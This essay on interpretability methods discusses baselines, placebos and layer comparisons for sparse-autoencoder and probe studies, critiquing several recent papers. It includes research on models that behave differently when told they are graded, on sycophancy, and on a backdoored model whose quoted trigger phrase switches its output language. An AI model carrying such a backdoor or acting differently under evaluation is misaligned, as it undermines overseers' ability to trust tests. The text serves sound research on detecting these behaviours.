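Length is among the easiest properties to match. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) compared benchmark questions with messages from real chatbot users to study whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The questions had a median length of 248 characters and the messages 113, so length alone could have separated many of them. Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 bins by length and drew as many user messages as there were questions in each bin, which left 1,076 texts of similar length in each set.

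Some differences can't be removed because they are part of the property. A prompt that assigns the model a villain's role has to mention the villain. The researcher can still put the same villain in the baseline, for example by asking for a summary of a story about him.

### A worked example: prompts that invite flattery

Suppose a researcher wants to find features for prompts that invite flattery, and carelessly compares "I just finished my first poem and I'm SO proud of it!! Isn't it amazing?" with "List three uses of baking soda." These prompts differ in length, topic, register, punctuation and nearly every word, so the top features might respond to poetry, capital letters or people talking about themselves.

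A matched pair removes most of this. Both prompts contain the same poem and end with "What do you think?", but one begins "I wrote this poem and I am proud of it" and the other begins "I wrote this short poem about a tired old king." The opening sentences are equally long and both present the user as the author. But only one contains the word "proud", so a feature that responds to that word would separate every pair built this way.

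A two-by-two design crosses the property with the wording, so "proud" appears in half of the inviting prompts and half of the neutral ones. The invented activations below show how three features would behave.

| Opening sentence | Invites flattery? | Feature for the word "proud" | Feature for the invitation | Feature for pride in one's own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I wrote this poem and I am proud of it. | yes | 6 | 4 | 6 |
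| I wrote this poem and I am fond of it. | yes | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| I wrote this short poem about a proud old king. | no | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| I wrote this short poem about a tired old king. | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The matched pair compares the first row with the last. The difference is 6 for the word feature, 4 for the invitation feature and 6 for the third feature, so the invitation feature, which the researcher wants, ranks lowest. The crossed design compares inviting with neutral prompts twice, once where both contain "proud" (rows 1 and 3) and once where neither does (rows 2 and 4). The word feature scores 0 both times, the invitation feature scores 4 both times, and the third feature scores 6 and then 0. The researcher should require a difference in each comparison instead of averaging them, because the third feature's average of 3 would hide the 0.

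This design controls for only one word. Both neutral sentences mention a king and neither inviting sentence does, so a feature for royalty would still separate the sets. Varying the poem's subject and adding essays and business plans would keep any one noun from correlating with the property.

The baseline also determines which property the comparison measures. In all four prompts the user is the author, so a feature that activates when users share their own work would not distinguish the prompts. If the neutral prompts were about a stranger's poem, that feature would rank highly. A researcher studying the user's hope for praise needs neutral prompts about the user's own work, while one studying how the model treats authors needs neutral prompts about a stranger's.

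*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) computes difference-in-means directions for three behaviours of instruction-tuned models: agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and praising the user. The two agreement directions are almost the same in early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but their cosine falls below 0.2 in middle layers. The praise direction stays nearly perpendicular to both at every depth. Comparing sycophantic answers with disagreeing ones would therefore fail to separate sycophantic agreement from agreement in general, at least in early layers. Agreement with a user who is right is the better baseline for sycophantic agreement, and praise needs a separate baseline.

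Comparing the selected features with random ones does not solve this problem. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) tests whether its sycophancy features track surface properties, such as verbosity or a polite tone, rather than sycophancy. It correlates the features' total activation with scores for seven attributes, compares these correlations with those of 1,000 random feature sets of the same size, and concludes that the features track sycophancy. But politeness and positive sentiment are among the seven attributes, so features that track only politeness could also beat the random sets on some of them. Varying politeness and sycophancy independently, for instance by including polite corrections and blunt flattery, would separate the two.

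### Comparing neutral prompts with each other

In a placebo comparison, the researcher runs the whole analysis on two groups of neutral prompts. Neither group has the property being studied, so any feature that separates them must reflect something else. With 100 flattery-inviting prompts, the researcher needs about 200 neutral ones. The main comparison uses the first 100, and the placebo compares these with the other 100. Splitting a single set of 100 would give groups of 50, whose averages are noisier than those in the main comparison.

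If the split is random, the placebo measures sampling noise, much like shuffling the labels. It can't reveal a confound, because both halves have the same style and topics. The researcher can therefore also split the neutral prompts by something unrelated to flattery, such as who wrote them or which dataset they came from. Suppose 300 features separate flattery-inviting from neutral prompts at some fixed AUROC, 2 separate random halves, and 240 separate neutral prompts by two different writers. Chance then explains almost none of the 300, but changing the writer produces nearly as many. If different people wrote the flattery-inviting and neutral prompts, the 300 features are weak evidence about flattery.

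Placebos are also useful for measuring behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 35 open models complied with harmful requests under different framings. Telling the model that the situation was real, or that a grader would assess its response, lowered average compliance by 4.8 to 5.8 percentage points. As a placebo, the study compared results on harmless prompts whose text was identical in every condition. The average difference was 0.14 percentage points and the largest was 0.83, or one answer in 120.

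This makes random variation in their setup an unlikely explanation for the drops. But adding any extra sentence, whatever it said, could still have caused them, since the control prompts had none. Adding a sentence of the same length about the weather to the control prompts would have tested that.

### A crossed design on a chat model

Devbunova studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with linear probes instead of an SAE. The full two-by-two design crossed context (evaluation or deployment, meaning ordinary use) with format (a rigid benchmark layout or free text).

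The evaluation prompts were questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K and, for the free-text version, the opening lines of conversations in MuTual, a dialogue dataset. The deployment prompts were the user messages in their original form, plus suitable ones that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. Devbunova trained one probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and user messages, and a second on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

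| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | User messages | User messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise the layout. It classified almost none of the user messages as evaluation after they were rewritten in an academic tone with the same structure, so formal style was not the cue. Some early rewrites contained answers that the rewriting model had filled in, and these hid part of the effect of format. With those answers present, the probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. The figure rose to 94–95% after Devbunova removed them.

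The second probe's success is harder to interpret because all the deployment prompts, and none of the evaluation prompts, come from one collection of user messages. Devbunova takes the success as evidence that the probe learned the context once it could no longer rely on format, but the probe could have learned to recognise that collection instead. The MuTual result makes this more likely, because the probe classified every MuTual prompt as evaluation even though the opening line of an everyday conversation has little to mark it as a test. A stronger test would use evaluation and deployment prompts from datasets not used in training.

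Nayan and colleagues used the same four groups to test whether models can identify evaluations when asked. The best AUROC across 32 model runs was 0.622. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but only 0.508, about chance, on these groups. They also ran a small SAE analysis on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. No feature's direction had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.20 with the direction of their evaluation probe, and most of the features with large activation differences responded to formatting.

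### Several control sets at once

When a property has several plausible confounds, a researcher can use a separate control set for each. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Forensics* for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a rare phrase. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models trained to continue an English text in French after the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and in German after a different phrase. These models continue text instead of answering in a chat template, so findings from them may not carry over to chat models.

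A feature that is active after the trigger might represent French, translation, or something common to most text rather than the trigger itself. To find features that respond to the trigger, the researchers compared 5,000 triggered prompts with two control sets. The first was 10,000 ordinary requests for translation into the target language, which should expose translation features. The second was 100,000 samples from the models' training data, including French text and code, with the triggers removed.

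They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that fall on the trigger) and recall (the share of triggers on which it fires). The test was demanding because they counted activations at the last token of the trigger but at every token of the controls. The training samples contain about 100 million tokens, so a feature that fired on every trigger and on only one control token in 10,000 would have about 10,000 false positives, a precision of one third and an F1 of 0.5. Several features in the 8B model still reached 0.99 or more.

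A high F1 still means only that a feature separates the trigger from these controls. In one SAE at layer 15, feature 11807 was the best detector of both the French and German triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. It could score that well on both only because neither analysis included the other trigger among its controls. Antoun and colleagues examined such overlaps separately and found shared detectors in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8B model.

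Both triggers are three Latin-looking words at the end of an English prompt, so feature 11807 might respond to any phrase of that kind. The design has no near-miss control, such as three other Latin-looking words or the trigger words in a different order, to test whether a feature responds specifically to the trigger. Reporting false alarms separately for each control set would also show whether they came from translation requests or ordinary text, which cannot be determined from a single F1 score. Even then, a feature that detects the trigger may not control the behaviour, and many of the near-perfect detectors in this study did not.

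### Do the top features follow form or topic?

Differences in wording matter less if highly ranked features mostly respond to what a text is about. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B, apparently in their base versions. It used 688 short texts in 241 matched sets, each expressing roughly the same content in two or three forms. One set is "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". Others pair Python code with a description of it, or give a phrase in Spanish, French and German.

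For each combination of topic and form, the post finds "specialist" features, which fire often on those texts and rarely on other topics. It then compares the top five specialists for two forms of the same topic by their Jaccard similarity, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. One shared feature gives 1/9 (0.11), and two give 2/8 (0.25). The average was 0.151 for GPT-2 Small and 0.181 for Gemma, so different forms of a topic typically shared one or two of their five specialists. In about a third of the comparisons, they shared none.

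Across the full set of feature activations, by contrast, texts on the same topic in different forms were more similar than texts on different topics. Their average cosine similarity was 0.825, compared with 0.695, in Gemma, and 0.503, compared with 0.137, in GPT-2 Small. The top-ranked features may therefore be more sensitive to wording than the activations as a whole, which is a concern for researchers who read only those features.

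The post reports no placebo comparison, which would make the low overlap easier to interpret. If two halves of the "8-3" texts also shared only one or two of their top five specialists, the lists would be unstable, and the low overlap would not be evidence about form. The forms also differ in length, and several of the "topics", such as formal writing and social media posts, are styles, so the topic clusters don't reflect meaning alone.

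### Are reasoning features only cue detectors?

Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, often using phrases like "wait" and "let me check". Several research groups have looked for SAE features that are more active on such text than on other text, and called them reasoning features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that this method mostly finds features that detect those phrases.

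They begin with a theorem on why sparsity might favour simple cues. They write an activation during reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", present in every reasoning text, and $g$ stands for everything else about the reasoning. The vector $g$ varies randomly from text to text, is spread evenly over $k-1$ further directions, and has an average squared length of 1. All $k$ directions are perpendicular, and the SAE's dictionary contains every one of them.

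With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best sparse code moves each coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and drops any coordinate smaller than that. The cue is a single large coordinate, so it loses $\lambda/2$ once. The rest of the reasoning consists of many small coordinates, and most of them vanish. If $z_{2:k}$ is the part of the code that represents them, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|z_{2:k}\|_2^2\right] \le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

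When $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the code keeps 0.8 of the cue, or 64% of its squared length, for any $k$. The exact formula behind the bound gives about 50% for the rest of the reasoning when it is spread over 4 directions and about 1% when it is spread over 100. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK.

The theorem assumes that the cue is the only stable part of reasoning. If reasoning also had a stable direction, sparsity would preserve that direction just as well. Most of the SAEs that Ma and colleagues test use JumpReLU, which neither result covers, although its thresholds also remove small values. They present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and it can't serve as more than that.

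#### The candidates and the injected tokens

The main experiments cover the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B and 12B at three layers each, and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at one layer. Ma and colleagues compared text from the Pile with reasoning text, which was either worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or answers to general questions with the reasoning written out. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's maximum activation in each text. For each of the 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d.

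They then tested whether a few words were enough to activate each feature. They found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active, inserted some of them into 500 texts from the Pile, and compared the result with 500 unaltered texts. A typical insertion was three tokens in a text of 64. They tried eight ways of inserting them, and classified each feature by whichever had the strongest effect. Adding up their results for all 1,400 candidates gives this picture:

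| Effect of inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible or not significant | the rest | 26% |

In the 14 main configurations, inserted tokens had at least a small effect on between 45% and 90% of candidates. The abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but the other eight, which add three more models and two other ways of ranking features, widen it to between 43% and 96%. The effects were much weaker in Gemma 2 2B, where inserted tokens had a large effect on at most 2% of candidates.

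Keeping the strongest of eight results favours the conclusion that tokens drive the features, but noise can explain little of the evidence for it. With 500 texts on each side, the standard error of Cohen's d is about 0.06, so a value of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero. Even with eight attempts, fewer than 1% of the features that tokens don't affect should reach 0.2 by chance.

A bigger problem is that Ma and colleagues had no placebo. They compared the altered texts with untouched ones, not with texts that had three unrelated tokens inserted. In the one configuration they break down by method, putting the tokens at the start worked best for 69.7% of features. Activations near the start of a text can be unusual whatever the words are, so some of the effect may come from the tokens' position.

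Inserted tokens also didn't fully reproduce the effect of reasoning text. In that configuration, the mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 with inserted tokens and 558 on reasoning text. Ma and colleagues describe the last two as being at parity, but the median was 69 with inserted tokens and 144 on reasoning text, compared with 26 on ordinary text.

#### The counterexamples

Inserting tokens barely affected the remaining features. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each main configuration, 248 in total, and gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro examples of text that activated each one. Gemini proposed what the feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text that should activate the feature, which counted if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase of real reasoning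 that should leave the feature inactive, which counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to write five candidates of each kind, and stopped early once three of each had succeeded.

None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and neither did any of the 126 tested in the other configurations. Most were ruled out after only one or two rounds of testing. For example, feature 13118 in Gemma 3 4B fires on text that breaks a problem into steps, but it also fired on instructions for packing china and ironing shirts, and it did not fire on a paraphrase of an arithmetic problem about clock times.

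To pass, a feature must respond to reasoning in any style and to nothing else, which is a strict standard. Some of the counterexamples are debatable. In one, a person works out that the plates need wrapping separately and then lists the steps. This is arguably planning, so a planning feature should fire. Some paraphrases also replace reasoning with a description of it. One original works through how many stickers Jane has left after giving some away, while its paraphrase explains that the problem needs basic arithmetic and describes the subtraction. Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and classified the features, so its criteria for reasoning affect both steps.

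A positive control would show whether any feature can pass the test. Ma and colleagues could have run the same procedure on features with agreed meanings, such as those for French text or legal terms. If Gemini could also find three false alarms and three misses for those features, the score of 0 out of 248 would be little evidence about reasoning in particular. Neither the paper's methods nor its list of appendices includes such a control.

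Ma and colleagues also chose their candidate features using a poorly matched baseline. Worked mathematics and general web text differ in topic, register and vocabulary, so ranking features by Cohen's d was likely to favour cue detectors. The comparison is a fair test of earlier studies that used the same kind of contrast. It leaves open whether a better baseline would produce better candidates, or whether reasoning is spread over many features, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

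#### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They first compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on a set of problems with reference solutions to the same problems, which keeps the topic constant. They then chose ten words that were much more frequent in the reasoning and that express doubt, reflection or exploration.

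They then looked for features that are more active near these words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, than elsewhere in the same reasoning texts. Their score is higher for features that respond to many of the ten words than for those that respond to one. They judged by hand that 46 of the 200 highest-scoring features represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

This baseline controls for topic, register and language much better than the Pile does. But its selection depends on the cue words, so a feature that only detects hesitant phrasing would score well.

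The steering results are the main evidence that these features do more. Galichin and colleagues strengthened ten features one at a time while the model solved problems. One feature lengthened the reasoning by 13.7% to 20.5%, depending on the benchmark, while another shortened it. Seven of the ten improved accuracy fairly consistently, by as much as 13.4 percentage points on a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, a gain of four correct answers.

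Ma and colleagues reply that a detector of the word "wait" could have the same effect. Strengthening it makes the model write "wait" more often, and the model then continues the way text usually does after "wait". Both explanations therefore predict longer reasoning.

A second experiment by Galichin and colleagues, which varied both the model and the text, is harder to explain by cue words alone. They started with an SAE trained on the base model Llama 3.1 8B with general text. They then trained it further on reasoning text, on the reasoning model, or on both in turn, and counted how many of the 46 features had a close match in each version.

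| | General text | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 4% |
| Reasoning model | 0% | 51% or 60%, depending on the order |

If the features only detected words, they should have appeared as soon as the SAE was trained on text full of those words, even in the base model, but only 4% did. However, the SAEs in the last cell went through two rounds of further training, and the others went through at most one. The 46 features also come from an SAE trained on the reasoning model with a mix of chat and reasoning text, so almost any feature from it might have its closest match in that cell. Checking 46 ordinary features from the same SAE in the same way would provide the missing baseline.

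The two papers never test the same features. Ma and colleagues reuse the SAE from Galichin and colleagues, but choose their candidates by comparison with the Pile and do not examine the 46 features. A two-by-two design could test those 46 directly by comparing careful reasoning with text such as recipes or travel directions, each with and without the ten words. A feature that fires on reasoning without the words and stays inactive on recipes that contain them would be hard to dismiss as a cue detector.

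## What can differences between layers show?

Researchers often repeat a comparison at every layer and plot the result against depth. Harmful and harmless requests might, for example, start to separate at layer 10 and lie furthest apart at layer 25. The curve alone can't show that the middle layers detect harm and the late layers produce the refusal, because the size of the activations, the direction and the SAE may all change from one layer to the next.

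### Why projections grow with depth

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the norm (length) of the residual vector usually increases. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction, the expected squared norm after $L$ layers is $L$. The norm is then about 3 after 9 layers and 6 after 36. It can grow faster in trained models, because when the norm is already large, a layer has to add a longer vector to have much effect.

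For a direction $d$ of length 1, the projection is the norm times the cosine:

$$x \cdot d = \|x\|\cos(x, d)$$

If the cosine is 0.1 at every layer, the projection is 5 where the norm is 50 and 40 where the norm is 400, although the alignment hasn't changed. Encoder activations have the same problem unless the SAE rescales its input, because a pre-activation is also a dot product.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of how traits pass from one language model to the next, the mean projection on the trait direction rises from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27, then falls to 108.4 at layer 28. Dividing the projection by the mean norm at the same layer gives 0.19 at layer 8, 0.33 at layer 14, and 0.42 at both layer 16 and layer 24. So alignment with the trait direction grows between layers 8 and 16 and then levels off, while the raw projection keeps rising until layer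 27.

The residual stream's norm grows differently in different models, so researchers should plot it for their own. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. The size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream was fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an architecture that rescales the stream after each addition to keep its norm roughly level. The norm also varies with token position. In Gemma 3 12B, the first position's norm is up to 11 times larger than normal, according to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), so an average over all tokens may mostly reflect the first one.

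### Putting layers on one scale

Researchers have three common remedies: use the cosine, divide the difference between conditions by the spread of the neutral condition, or report how accurately the projection classifies held-out prompts. This invented example compares them. The accuracies are for normally distributed projections with the same spread in both conditions, classified with a cut-off halfway between the means.

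| | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 50 | 200 | 400 |
| Mean projection, neutral prompts | 3 | 12 | 24 |
| Mean projection, test prompts | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Standard deviation, neutral prompts | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Raw difference | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Difference in cosine | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Difference divided by spread | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Held-out accuracy | 84% | nearly 100% | 69% |

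The raw difference is largest at layer 25, where the conditions overlap most. The cosine does not change with depth, and the other two measures peak at layer 15.

The cosine removes the norm, which seems to carry little information about most concepts. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained probes on raw activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the norm alone. Rescaling barely reduced accuracy, and the norm-only probes performed close to chance. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which classifies prompts by how their projections change across layers, found that normalising both the activation and the direction raised F1 by 1.8 to 2.3 points on three models, according to the paper's table (its text gives 1.3 to 1.8).

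But the cosine can change for reasons unrelated to the conditions. Suppose an activation has norm 400 and projection 40, and the next layer adds the same vector to every prompt, with length 300 and perpendicular to both the activation and the direction. The norm becomes 500 and the cosine falls from 0.10 to 0.08, but the conditions are as far apart as before. The drop still affects the model, because each layer normalises the stream before processing it and the direction now makes up a smaller share. However, the cosine only approximates what the next layer receives, because the normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that these weights change systematically with depth in 16 language models.

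Dividing the difference by the neutral spread measures separation, but the result depends heavily on the choice of neutral prompts. At a template token, which is the same in every prompt, early-layer activations are nearly identical, so the spread is tiny and a trivial difference can look very large. Held-out accuracy has a familiar scale and a known chance level, but like AUROC it stops rising once the conditions no longer overlap. Plotting accuracy next to the standardised difference avoids most of these problems, and the norm curve helps explain any disagreement with the raw projections.

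### One direction or many

A researcher can follow one direction through all the layers or fit a new one at each layer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) takes the first approach in 18 base and instruction-tuned models, using the output vector of the token that the model ends up predicting. The dot product of this vector with the final activation gives the token's score. Because the direction is the same at every layer, a change in the normalised projection reflects a change in the activations. Guda points out that it doesn't show that the prediction was already fixed at an early layer.

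Projecting each layer onto a fixed direction can show where that component enters the residual stream and how long it stays, but it can miss information that the model stores in a different direction at other layers. Fitting a new direction at each layer finds such information, but the resulting curve doesn't show that the layers represent the same thing. For example, a probe at layer 5 might separate harmful from harmless requests by topic, while a probe at layer 25 detects the coming apology.

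Testing each direction at other layers helps show whether a state is stable across layers. Suppose a direction fitted at layer 8 has an AUROC of 0.95 there and 0.55 at layer 24, while one fitted at layer 24 has 0.97 there and 0.52 at layer 8. AUROC barely changes when each direction is tested at its own layer, which suggests a stable state, but neither direction does much better than chance at the other layer. Either the model represents the same information in a different direction at each layer, or the two directions capture different information. Crossed prompts, such as harmful requests that the model answers, can help decide between these explanations.

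Fitted directions also produce a rising curve from noise alone. If the direction at layer $l$ is the difference in means $\Delta\mu_l$ scaled to length 1, then the difference between the conditions along it is

$$\Delta\mu_l \cdot \frac{\Delta\mu_l}{\|\Delta\mu_l\|} = \|\Delta\mu_l\|,$$

which is never negative. For two random groups of $n$ prompts, this length is about $r\sqrt{2/n}$, where $r$ is the typical distance of an activation from the mean. With 100 prompts per group, it would rise from 3.5 to 28 as $r$ grew from 25 to 200. Scoring new prompts removes this bias, because random groups then differ by zero on average.

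Real mean differences also grow a great deal across layers. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) fitted a direction for warmth at each layer but excluded the final layer from its analysis, because the mean difference there was 10 to 60 times as long as at interior layers.

Some studies mix the two approaches. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six kinds of preference training to three instruction-tuned models. They fitted a new probe at every layer and called the layer with the highest AUROC the best. They then measured a single SAE feature at the layer where they had trained the SAE and at each tuned model's best layer. A low value at a layer the SAE wasn't trained on could mean that the feature is absent, or that the layer represents the same information differently. The SAEs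 are also weak evidence because Sinha and colleagues trained each on only 200,000 tokens.

### Following features between layers

SAE features are even harder to follow, because researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer. Feature 500 at layer 10 has no connection with feature 500 at layer 11. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, compare the two sets through the matrix

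$$M = W_{\text{enc}}^{(l+1)}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{(l)},$$

whose entry $M_{ji}$ is the dot product of feature $i$'s decoder direction with the encoder direction of feature $j$ one layer later. If feature $i$ writes along (0.8, 0.6), and two features in the next SAE read along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the entries are 0.8 and 0.6. Feature $i$ then has two partial successors and no single match.

The matrix leaves out the encoder's bias and the rule that decides which features are active, so a large entry shows only a potential link. With ordinary SAEs, it also omits the computation of the layer in between. Kaneko and colleagues therefore trained sparse features at each layer to predict those at the next. This gave closer matches than the alternatives in eight small models, apparently all base models, though they acknowledge that their training partly guarantees that result. *Semantic Optimal Transport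 for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) instead matches whole distributions of features.

Another approach is to train one dictionary on several layers. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, Google also offers crosscoders trained on the joined residual streams of four layers, so each feature has a defined counterpart in all four layers.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the activations from every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. They worked mainly with Pythia base models. Over 10 million tokens, individual features were active at many layers, but on any one token a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. The variance in the layer at which a feature was active was about a hundred times larger across tokens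 than within a single token. The researchers had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream carries information forward.

An average curve can hide the fact that a feature is active at different layers on different prompts. If a feature has the value 10 at a different layer on each of ten prompts, and 0 at the other nine layers, its average is 1 at all ten layers. A feature with the value 1 at every layer on every prompt would produce the same curve. Plotting a few individual prompts would reveal the difference.

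The brief activations may partly come from the SAE. Lawson and colleagues used a TopK SAE, which keeps only the 32 largest feature activations, so a feature can drop out at the next layer because others have grown. They also used a learned linear map to translate every layer into the final layer's coordinates, in case the model was rotating its representations, but the pattern remained. Their SAEs fit newer models less well, leaving about 10% of the variance unexplained for Pythia, 21% for Gemma 2 2B and 30% for Llama 3.2 3B.

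### Why feature counts don't compare

Some papers count the separating features at each layer and treat the count as a measure of how much the model is doing there. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, counted features for requests that called for one of 15 tools, such as a weather service or a calendar. A feature was shared if it activated above 0.1 for every tool, and specific if it did so for exactly one. These are the counts for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B:

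| Layer | Shared features | Specific features |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 41 | 3 |
| 13 | 27 | 36 |
| 17 | 12 | 125 |
| 22 | 13 | 81 |

Wu and colleagues warn that counts are comparable only within one SAE, and each row uses a different one, so comparing rows doesn't establish that the model chooses a tool around layer 17. Because of feature splitting, one SAE may have a single weather feature where another has four, even if both have the same width and sparsity. The warning also applies to the paper's own remark that tool-specific counts generally rise with depth.

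The counts also predicted behaviour poorly. At the deepest layer tested, the base version of Gemma 3 270M had 77 specific features and the tuned version had 16, yet steering did not change the base model's choice of tool. As a control, the researcher could sort requests that need no tool into 15 groups by topic and count the features specific to one group, using the same SAE at each layer. If that count also peaked at layer 17, the peak would be weak evidence about tools.

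### What features do at different depths

Researchers can study depth from the weights without choosing any prompts. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared each feature's encoder direction with the vectors of the model's input tokens to find which tokens tend to activate it, and its decoder direction with the output vectors to find which tokens it makes more likely. A feature passed their test if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in meaning, and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens.

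In Llama 3.1 8B, features that respond to particular input tokens were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the network. Features that promote particular output tokens were rare in the first layers but made up more than half of all features at the last layer. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, both kinds of feature were common near the first and last layers and less common in the middle.

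The difference probably comes from tied embeddings. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens, while Llama 3.1 8B uses a separate matrix for each. In Gemma, a direction that matches a token as an input therefore also matches it as an output, so neither test can distinguish a feature that responds to the token from one that promotes it. A researcher who ran only the output test could wrongly conclude that early Gemma features promote words and early Llama features have no recognisable function.

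The middle layers were more closely related to attention, which moves information between positions. Liu and Deng measured how strongly each feature's decoder direction would affect attention in the next layer. The total peaked in the middle layers in Gemma, and its absolute size peaked there in Llama.

These results appear to come from base models, and they compare different SAEs across layers. But the pass rates varied across layers in nearly the same way when Liu and Deng changed the thresholds, especially for the output test. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a feature that passed also changed the score of its top token more than removing a similar feature that failed. If instruction-tuned models follow the same pattern, a feature that separates harmful requests at layer 3 is more likely to detect a word in the request, and one at the last layer is more likely to promote a word such as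 "Sorry". In Gemma, the researcher has to check whether the feature detects a word or promotes one.

### Where the model decides

The layer where two conditions separate best need not be the layer that determines the model's response. Suppose the requests in only one condition contain the word "explosives". Attention copies information about the word from its own position to the last token at layer 8, but the model doesn't use that information to produce a refusal until layer 24. The last-token activations may then separate the conditions perfectly from layer 8 onwards. The separation can also be best after the response is determined, if the last layers only strengthen a word that earlier layers have already selected.

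Information that can be read from a model's activations may not reflect a choice the model has made. In tool-calling experiments, Wu and colleagues predicted the required tool by comparing the chat model's activation with the average activation for each tool. A separate sentence encoder given only the request did about as well, so the activation might have carried only the meaning of the request.

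One experiment tested whether the readout tracked the model's choice or only the request by changing the order of the tools in the prompt, which sometimes changed the model's answer. A predictor that used only the request would match the old and new answers equally often. At the last layer of Gemma 3 4B, the prediction matched the answer given under the same order 172 times and the answer from the other order 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen3 4B and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B, and neither model passed the test fixed in advance. None of the three models passed at the middle layers where steering had the clearest advantage over raising the score of the tool's name. At those layers, the tool label was readable, but there was no good evidence that the readout tracked the model's choice.

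Intervention results support the same conclusion. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni, steering at the layer where the probe performed best worked no better than steering in a random direction.

A separation in late layers may also reflect only the prediction of the next word. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B and found that those in the second half mattered for the current prediction but had little effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the top. They used only ten mathematics problems for most of these tests. Still, a difference that appears only in late layers at the end of the prompt is weak evidence for a regime supposed to shape the whole answer. Measuring the same direction at later tokens of the answer would show whether the difference lasts.

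Choosing the best layer after seeing the results is another selection step, so the winner's curse inflates that layer's score too. Suppose the true accuracy is 70% at each of 30 layers, and the researcher tests every layer on the same 50 prompts. If the errors were independent across layers, the best layer would score about 83% on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are correlated, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

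Wu and colleagues chose their middle layers on the same requests they evaluated, and list this as a limitation. The advantage over raising the name's score remained when they held out a different request for each tool, but they did not reselect the layers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* states that its main layer, 24, was not preregistered, and reports the result at all 28 layers. The projection was positive for all twenty prompts at every layer, so at least that finding does not depend on the choice of layer.

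## Would the same analysis find features in noise, or different ones with another autoencoder?

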